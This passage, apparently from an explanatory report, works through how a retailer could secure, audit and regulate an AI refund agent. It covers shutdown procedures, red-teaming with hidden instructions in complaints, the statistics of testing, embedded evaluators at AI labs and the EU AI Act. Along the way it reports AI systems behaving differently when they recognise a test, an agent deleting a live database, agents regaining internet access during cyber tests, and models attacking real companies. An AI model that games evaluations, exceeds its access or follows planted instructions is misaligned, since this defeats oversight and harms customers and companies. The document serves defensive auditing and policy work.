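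The retailer should usually revoke the agent's access to payments first, because the payment system will then reject new requests even if the command to halt the model fails. Cutting access suddenly can leave a refund paid but not recorded, and a clerk who reopens the case might pay it again. To prevent this, the software can give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject any number already used.

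Undoing changes is slower. Restoring last night's database would erase the agent's false entries, but also every legitimate change staff and customers have made since. If the log holds the old value of each field, the retailer can reverse the agent's changes alone, after checking that nobody has since edited the same fields. It can ask customers to return money, but they may not do so. It cannot recall an e-mail that contained somebody else's address, so it has to warn that person. If the agent has memory, staff should copy that memory for investigators and then clear whatever the agent stored during the attack. Otherwise a planted instruction may remain when the agent restarts.

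### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

Some stops should be automatic. According to Anthropic, after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user to approve further actions, or ends the program if no user is present. The refund agent could pause after several refused calls in one case, or when the hourly refund total reaches twice its usual level.

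A clerk on duty should also be able to stop the agent without a manager's consent, and should do so when in doubt, unlike the OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert. A false alarm does the retailer little harm, because an hour's pause sends about 208 cases to clerks, or roughly ten hours' work at three minutes each. Marlin warns that a false alarm could take down something critical, and the decision would be much harder for an agent that helps to run a hospital or a power grid. He also expects attackers to target the shutdown control, so even the retailer should require a secure login to use it.

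Restarting should have a stricter rule than stopping, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after the company resumed its cyber tests in July 2026. The retailer could require two people to approve a restart, one of whom can explain what went wrong, and then run the agent for a day with a much lower refund cap. It should also rehearse the whole procedure on a test system, because staff may otherwise not know how to cancel the 18:00 payments during an attack.

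## What would a safety audit examine, and how much can it prove?

The retailer's written controls now include a limit of one record per case, a €200 ceiling, a daily cap, clerks for risky refunds, a log and a shutdown procedure. An audit tests whether these controls work by comparing the system or the company with stated criteria. Narrow criteria work best because two auditors are more likely to agree on whether the refund agent can export a list of customers than on whether it is "safe".

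### The model, the system and the company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits into three levels. A model-level audit tests how the model behaves, for example whether its filters withstand attacks. A system-level audit tests the access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response around the model. A governance-level audit examines who may make decisions, who is told about problems and who can overrule whom.

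| Level | A question about the refund agent | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model obey instructions hidden in a complaint? | Fast | High |
| System | Can the agent open a second customer's record? | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Who may restart the agent after a shutdown? | Slowly | Low |

The last two columns give Gomez and colleagues' ratings, which are judgements about frontier developers, not measurements. Their reasons also apply to the retailer. Attackers keep finding new ways to get round a model's training, and few people have the skills to test it, whereas ordinary IT auditors already know how to check a login system. Because the retailer only rents its model, it will probably have to rely on the developer's published tests for the model and spend its own budget on checking the system.

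Audits at each level miss problems that audits at the others catch. A system-level audit of Replit's coding agent would have found that it could delete a live database, however well the model scored in tests. No test of a model would have revealed that OpenAI had no reliable channel for warning the Australian government about a breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only one part. A retailer makes this error if it tells customers that its refund agent is secure because the agent's model resisted prompt injection on a benchmark.

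### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose an outside auditor has two weeks and 90 days of logs, which cover 450,000 cases. She starts with an inventory of everything the agent can reach. The retailer's own diagram is a poor source because it shows what the designers intended. She gets a list of the agent's credentials from the identity system, a list of the accounts those credentials open from the database, and a list of accepted keys from the payment company, then looks for differences between them. If the payment company still accepts a key that nobody at the retailer remembers, someone could use it to pay refunds without going through the agent's controls.

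Next she compares the permissions the agent holds with those it has used. Say it holds 14 and used nine in the 90 days. If the other five include bulk export and changing a delivery address, the retailer should remove them unless it can name a case that needs them. Some rarely used permissions are legitimate, since a summer's logs would not show what the agent needs for Christmas returns. Frequent use doesn't prove need either, so an agent that searches the whole customer table for every complaint should still lose that permission. The auditor can also compare volumes. At one record per case, the agent should have opened about 450,000 records, so if the database logged 520,000 openings, the retailer should explain the extra 70,000.

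For the red-teaming, she opens ordinary customer accounts and behaves like a dishonest customer. She hides instructions in white text and in attached photographs, asks for somebody else's address, says that a clerk has already agreed to pay, and splits one large claim into several small ones. When an attack nearly works, she tries variations of it. She also bypasses the model and uses the agent's credentials to send requests straight to the payment system. She tries €201, then £200, which is worth more than €200, then €150 twice for an order that cost €150. These direct tests give the firmest results of the audit because the payment system is ordinary code, so she can read the rule as well as try to break it.

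All this should happen on a copy of the system that uses test money. She first has to check that the copy has the same permissions as the original and cannot reach real customers, because Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 began with a test environment that was not set up the way the testers believed.

The auditor can use the logs to check some things completely. Software can compare every payment on the payment company's statement with the log, and can recalculate the chain of hashes and compare it with the copies stored elsewhere. A person has to judge whether a refund was justified, so the auditor reads a random sample. She must draw the sample herself, because the company could choose cases that make it look good. Reading 600 cases at three minutes each takes 30 hours. If six of the 600 refunds were wrong, the best estimate is an error rate of 1 per cent, or 50 cases a day, although the true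 figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 110 a day. Even this imprecise estimate is enough to show that the retailer has a problem.

The auditor runs the shutdown drill at a busy hour, without warning the clerk on duty. She queues a test refund for the evening payment run, then reports a fake attack. She records when the model halts, when the payment system starts rejecting the agent's requests, and whether anyone remembers to cancel the queued refund. Then she tries a token issued before the shutdown. If cancelled tokens keep working until their 15 minutes run out, the agent's recent caseload implies that about 52 are live at any moment. Together they could still pay out €10,400, a risk the retailer should know about even if it decides to accept it.

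The auditor's report should state each finding specifically enough that someone can act on it and test it again. A programmer can act on "The agent used its credentials to export 1,000 test records in a single request", but not on "Access controls need strengthening". Each finding should include the evidence, the person responsible for fixing it and a deadline. After the fix, the auditor repeats the failed test with variations, because the programmer may have blocked only the exact request in the report.

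### What a clean result leaves open

If red-teaming finds no failures, an auditor can reverse the calculation used earlier for the Future of Life Institute's tiers to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 such tests, an agent that handles 5,000 cases a day may still fail in up to 0.1 per cent of them, or about five a day.

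Running 3,000 test complaints takes less than a day, since the agent handles more than that daily. Checking whether it handled each one correctly takes a person about 150 hours, at three minutes per case. A bound ten times tighter needs 30,000 tests and 1,500 hours of checking. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound rises to roughly 0.16 per cent, or eight failures a day. After fixing that failure, the retailer needs new tests, because it has adjusted the agent to fit the original 3,000 and passing them again wouldn't restore the clean result.

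Attackers can push failures above even the modest bound of five a day. Suppose that one hostile message in a thousand gets through, a rate that 3,000 clean tests cannot quite rule out. A fraudster who sends 1,000 different versions then has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. An average failure rate is useful for predicting failures with honest customers, but not for predicting whether a fraudster will succeed. Because of such attackers, tests of the payment system are more valuable than tests of the model.

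Updates are a more mundane problem, because the 3,000 tests describe one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could describe a model three releases old. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For the refund agent, the retailer's software could record the versions the auditor tested and flag the audit as out of date as soon as one changes. Replacing the model would invalidate the red-teaming results, but the test of the €200 limit would still hold if the payment system had not changed.

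Models also tend to follow their rules more strictly when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of suspecting that the conversation was artificial in about 13 per cent of automated scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report based on the Guardian's coverage. If the refund agent recognised 13 per cent of 3,000 tests and behaved well in those only for that reason, just 2,610 tests would count, and the upper bound would rise from five failures a day to nearly six.

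That correction would be small, but the 13 per cent covers only the cases in which the model showed that it recognised the test, in one set of scenarios. If a model recognised every test without showing it, the tests would be worthless. Anthropic's answer is to make test scenarios look more like normal use. A retailer is well placed to do this because it can build tests from hundreds of thousands of real complaints. It could also add test complaints to the live queue, as long as the payment system is set up not to pay them.

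A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. The Anthropic models that attacked real companies in 2026 had at least partly persuaded themselves that everything was a simulation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will always behave well when it suspects a test.

### How far the auditor has to trust the company

The refund agent's auditor has white-box access to the retailer's software but only black-box access to the model. This is usually enough for her purposes. Someone auditing the model's developer would need more access, because that auditor has to judge whether training produced dangerous abilities and whether the company would react if it did. Brundage and colleagues say such an auditor might need the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff.

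They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the industry's best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. At this level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system's properties. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. It lets the auditor draw some conclusions about risks across the whole company.

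AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would take still less for granted and would cover all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. An audit at any level available today therefore assumes some honesty on the company's part. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that it expected its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

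The scale is for frontier developers, but a retailer can use the idea behind it. An auditor who receives a list of permissions from the customer service manager can only report what the manager told her. If she gets the list from the database and the payment company, the manager would have to tamper with two systems, one of them outside the retailer, to mislead her. Getting that extra confidence takes a small company perhaps a day's work, but nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for a laboratory with thousands of machines and models that change daily.

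Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and would presumably gain work if auditing spread. Their argument may still be right, and they are open about how much of the scheme is still impossible, but their interest in it is a reason to look for evidence that audits at AAL-1 or AAL-2 find problems the company had missed. Little such evidence exists so far.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

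Frontier companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally, which most rules that apply on release do not cover. A White House accord signed that month also includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

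Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

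METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and needs no approval. Readers told that "independent experts reviewed" a model therefore need to know the terms of the review, because an evaluator who needs permission to publish may have found something the public will never hear about.

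Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the pilot as exactly the sort of oversight people have been asking for.

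They don't really conflict, since Krell too would rather have the six than not. His objection also applies less to some tasks. Six people can't read everything, but they can pick a few of the company's most important safety claims and try to disprove them. Apollo Research proposes an audit of this kind, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It focuses on scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. A developer can weaken such an audit by not making the claims it would find hardest to defend. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having auditors check a company's practices against regulations and industry standards as well as its own claims.

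A bigger difference from banking is that bank examiners work for a regulator with the legal power to compel a bank to act, while METR can do little more than publish. Apollo Research itself says that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

### What redactions do to a finding

METR had piloted company-wide assessment earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

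Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports on a more recent assessment. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and held around fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Even deep access produced a wide range, mostly because the question is hard.

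Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public knows this because the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026 allows it to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

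Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that the assessment was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to any particular redaction.

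A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations and to let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Such disagreement is useful because a company has an incentive to interpret its thresholds generously, and an outsider who has seen the same data can point out when it does.

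### Auditors on the payroll

An internal audit function is a cheaper and older way for a company to check itself. This department examines the rest of the company and reports directly to the board, and listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers should consider one too, partly because outside testing in late 2025 concentrated on narrow technical questions and seldom examined how a company makes decisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects its signatories to make someone responsible for reporting to the board on whether risk controls are adequate.

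Internal auditors can see confidential material without it leaving the company, and they are there all year. The objection is that they work for the company. Reporting to the board protects them from the managers whose work they examine, but not from a board that does not want to hear about problems. Gomez and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. The head of audit can then follow up on findings after the specialists leave.

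More frequent audits keep the findings current but disrupt the staff who have to answer questions, so a retailer can vary the frequency by subject. Software could compare granted and used permissions every week at almost no cost. A shutdown drill every three months seems sensible, and a review of who may restart the agent is needed perhaps once a year. Many retailers have no internal auditors, but they can give the task to someone in finance or security. The customer service manager shouldn't do it, because their budget benefits from the agent.

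### Who pays, and what the auditor may see

An auditor hired by the retailer may hesitate to write a critical report because it could lose her the next contract. Financial auditing has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

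METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (prepaid use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Tokens can be worth a good deal, as the model fees for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack show. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum would rule out any payment or reward that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Free tokens can meet the first condition. A large consultancy such as Accenture, which also evaluates for Anthropic, may find the second harder to meet, because consultancies tend to do business with a wide range of companies.

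Non-profits can't audit every company that runs an agent, so someone else will have to pay for most audits. An insurer that would have to cover the damage from a leak of a retailer's customer records is one candidate, because it has a stronger reason than the retailer's managers to want to learn about problems early. But it will focus on the losses it insures, which may not include a customer's distress at finding that her address was sent to a stranger.

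Giving an auditor full access creates another place from which secrets can leak. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems for a way in. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached sensitive information and calls both incidents near misses. Companies therefore have a legitimate security reason to restrict auditors' access, though it can also be a convenient excuse to avoid scrutiny.

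Technical measures can remove much of the conflict. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms, where auditors examine material that they cannot take away, and access that expires or limits how much they can read in an hour. An audit firm can also apply least privilege to its own staff. METR (2026) lets its researchers view transcripts only from the models they are authorised to study. The refund agent's auditor, like the agent itself, does not need all 400,000 customer files. She could work on the retailer's premises with names and addresses masked, and ask for the full text of a case only when she needs it.

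Auditors also lack agreed standards. Two firms could both certify the refund agent, one after testing it with 3,000 hostile messages and the other after talking to the manager, and customers would see the same certification. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators of AI laboratories need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited, and they want a non-profit body to audit them, modelled on the one that oversees the financial auditors of American listed companies.

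If standards are fixed early, companies will do only what they require. A checklist from 2024 would probably have barely covered agents that exchange messages through a package store. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want auditors to be free to choose their methods and follow up what they find. A workable minimum for business agents might standardise the report instead of the tests. Auditors would have to state which versions they examined, what access they had, how many tests they ran and how many failed, who paid them, and what the company removed before publication. A retailer's customers would seldom read such a report, but its insurer, its payment company and a regulator could, and they would see if the auditor had only interviewed the manager.

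## What does the European Union's AI Act require?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not require anyone to audit the retailer's refund agent. Providers assess their own systems even for most uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July, postponed the stage that covers high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

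| Date | What starts to apply | Who it affects in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; training of staff | The retailer |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | The model's developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency towards users; fines for model providers | Both |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses | The retailer, if it changes the agent's task |
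| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Neither |

The two high-risk dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The postponed dates are now fixed, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies should not expect another extension if the remaining standards are late too.

### Two routes to an agent

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The company that trained the model has one set of duties, and whoever built the agent has another.

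The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines that work with varying autonomy and infer how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every element of this definition. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that it may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). His concern seems weak for the refund agent, because an instruction to pay €40 is an output that changes something in a virtual environment.

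The Act imposes few duties for an AI system unless it is high-risk, which for software like this depends on the list of uses described earlier. The European Commission can add uses to that list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, shows that the criteria for doing so include how autonomously a system acts, how much data it processes and how easily someone can reverse its results. The refund agent would score fairly high on the first two, but the Commission may only add uses within the eight existing areas, so covering refunds would need new legislation.

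### What the refund agent has to do now

As both provider and deployer of the refund agent, the retailer must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers. The Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, which appears to cover e-mails that the agent generates.

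The retailer must take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the Omnibus clarified that it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. It must also avoid the prohibited practices, which include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. An agent that tricked customers out of valid refunds would use the kind of technique the ban describes, but losing €40 probably isn't significant harm.

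None of these duties limits what the agent can access. Under the AI Act alone, the retailer could give the agent all 400,000 records, set no daily cap and keep no log, though data protection law is stricter. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, describes a related limit of disclosure labels, which show how content was made but not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it.

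The EU can also write rules around what agents do. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with an article on software that concludes contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price) or none (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). The article would not cover the refund agent, because it works for the shop, but it would cover a shopping assistant that the same retailer offered to its customers. The Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal.

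### The same agent, deciding on credit

Suppose the retailer starts to offer payment by instalments and has the agent decide which customers qualify. The new task needs less access than the old one, because the agent reads one customer's record and a credit report and cannot pay out money. The agent still becomes high-risk, because the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example.

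The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Judging somebody's finances from personal data is profiling, so the retailer could not use the exemption. The list's entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so an agent that only flagged suspicious refund claims would not be listed, even if it wrongly accused some customers.

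From 2 December 2027, the credit agent would have to meet the following requirements, among others.

| Article | Duty | What it could mean for the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Find, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life | Test payslips that contain hidden instructions |
| 12: logs | Record relevant events automatically | Store each tool call, the record opened and the model's version |
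| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | A clerk can reverse a refusal or halt the agent |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cyber security | Perform consistently and resist outsiders' attempts to change the output | Software outside the model decides whose record the agent can open |
| 26: deployers | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign competent overseers | Trained clerks have the authority to overrule the agent |

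Article 9 covers prompt injection, even though no retailer intends it, because providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse to include foreseeable human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems, and it is now foreseeable that an applicant might hide an instruction in a payslip.

Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. The retailer might let the agent use the wrong person's data in at most one application in 1,000. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would then need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets that limit. But the Act does not set the threshold, so a lax retailer could choose one in 100 and need only 300 tests. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and for a credit agent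 the provider makes that judgement first.

The requirement for human oversight is similarly flexible. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers intervene, but a clerk need not approve every decision. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. That is sensible, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, but the Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A retailer that tests its overseers by planting invented cases among the real ones would have better evidence than the Act requires.

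Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is longer than the four months suggested earlier for the refund agent's full messages. The retailer could still store applicants' documents separately, as long as an investigator can identify risky situations from the log itself.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring least privilege, though it does not use the term. Nannini and colleagues argue that its cyber security requirement must cover the permissions of an agent that uses tools, and that software outside the model should restrict them. The details depend on an unfinished standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk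 systems has been published, on quality management. Until the others are published, each provider must decide for itself what "appropriate" security means for an agent.

The retailer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Because the task is credit scoring, the retailer must also assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and send the results to the authority. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

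For most high-risk duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to a large retailer, so one with a turnover of €400 million could owe up to €15 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €20 million would be €600,000.

High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though this exemption does not apply to systems meant for public authorities. A retailer that launched the credit agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for a while. Few agents keep the same underlying model for years, and replacing it would probably count as a significant change. The rule still gives companies a reason to rush systems into use and then delay improving them.

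### Most providers mark their own work

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight listed areas, including credit, use internal control, which does not involve a notified body (an outside assessor approved by the authorities). Providers of biometric systems may also use internal control if they have fully applied suitable harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product.

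*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and check the design and development process. The provider then declares conformity and registers the system.

The refund agent's auditor checked the retailer's account against outside sources, but internal control does not require anyone to do this. If the retailer's engineers forgot about an old key that can still open every record, they would probably leave it out of the documentation, and the assessment would not reveal the problem.

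The arguments for internal control are mostly practical. Compulsory outside assessment would need many more qualified assessors, and authorities can still demand a provider's documents and investigate a system after launch. But that investigation may come too late for people whom a credit agent has already refused. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

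### Who becomes the provider?

If the retailer buys a finished refund agent from a software company instead of building one, it would start as a deployer. Article 25 makes it the provider if it puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, substantially modifies such a system, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the retailer switched the agent it bought from handling refunds to assessing customers' credit, it would therefore become a provider, possibly without anyone there noticing. A manager might only rewrite the agent's instructions and connect it to a credit bureau, which could take an afternoon. The retailer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software that another company wrote.

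The new provider could not do this alone. The amended Article 25 sets out the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider must give the new one, and requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components. According to Legal 500, a breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. That should help a small retailer deal with a large developer, which could otherwise refuse to explain how it tests its model or when it will change the model. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these roles.

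The Commission's AI Office supervises an agent, with some exceptions, if the same company or group develops both the agent and its model. If a retailer builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the retailer. After a prompt injection, the national authority might examine the permissions the retailer gave the agent while the AI Office examines how well the model resists planted instructions, and neither would necessarily see the whole failure.

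### The draft guidelines and chains of agents

Companies have had to prepare without final guidance on which systems are high-risk. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026, partly because it wanted more time to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It issued a draft on 19 May but had not adopted a final text by 20 November. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*.

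The most important passage for agents treats those that coordinate their work as one system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the test is whether their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Suppose the retailer splits the credit task among three agents. One collects an applicant's payment history, another summarises it, and a third recommends yes or no. The retailer could not claim that the first two merely prepare documents and only the third is high-risk.

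An unplanned link between agents is harder to classify. The refund agent writes the outcome of each case into the customer's record. If the credit agent later reads "four refunds in two months" and refuses an instalment plan, the refund agent's output has influenced a credit decision. On a broad reading of the draft, the refund agent might then be part of a high-risk system. On a narrower reading, which seems more natural, it is just one source of data because the two agents do not coordinate their work. The retailer could avoid the question by not letting the credit agent see refund histories, which would be an unusual case of an access limit affecting a system's classification under the Act.

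### Can an agent that changes still comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after its provider has assessed it. A credit agent could drift because the developer updates the model, the agent saves notes from earlier cases, or a connected service starts to return different data.

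The argument depends on the Act's concept of a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must assess the system again after such a change. If it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot tell whether it must repeat the assessment. It also cannot show that the agent still performs consistently or that the existing risk assessment still describes the system.

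That reasoning is hard to fault, but it depends almost entirely on the word "untraceable". If the law requires a provider to track changes, a provider that cannot track them fails almost by definition. It would be more useful to know how many agents this rules out, which depends largely on how companies build them.

The retailer can make most changes to the credit agent traceable. It can record every change to instructions and tools, and use a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one, although developers eventually retire old models. It can also clear the agent's memory after each application, but then the agent cannot learn from its mistakes.

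Records of changes may miss some drift, for instance when a developer alters a model without announcing it. The retailer could look for this drift by running the agent on the same 3,000 old applications every week. By the earlier rule of thumb, this gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one altered decision if a change affects 0.1 per cent of them. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so the retailer would first have to measure this ordinary variation and then look for an increase, which takes more tests. It should also compare tool calls, because an agent that started to consult applicants' postcodes would have drifted in an important way even if its decisions stayed the same.

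Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The retailer could specify, for example, that the agent may remember which document formats it failed to read but nothing about applicants. It is unclear whether saving notes counts as continuing to learn when the model itself stays the same.

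The conclusion therefore applies most strongly to agents that keep an open-ended memory, choose their own tools and run on a model that changes without notice. For a credit agent with fixed tools and no lasting memory, it is more of a design constraint than a ban. No authority has had to decide this yet, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that a provider's basic task is to list every external action the agent takes, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list is useful even if one rejects the drift argument, because without it the retailer could not have noticed that refund histories were influencing credit decisions.

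### Duties for the model underneath

The Act also covers agents through its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards placing it in this category. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment that runs them from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, well before those for high-risk systems.

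The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. It is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

The Code deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Signatories have to consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, what tools and computing power it can access, how closely people oversee it, and how it interacts with other AI systems. Their tests must match the tools and surrounding software the model is expected to have in use, so a test of a bare chatbot would be inadequate for a model the developer sells for building agents. The Code also mentions possible safeguards, including ways to identify models and monitor incidents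 where many agents interact.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator despite a proper search. This is a stronger outside check than most high-risk systems get, but it covers only the model and its systemic risks, not what a retailer connects to the model.

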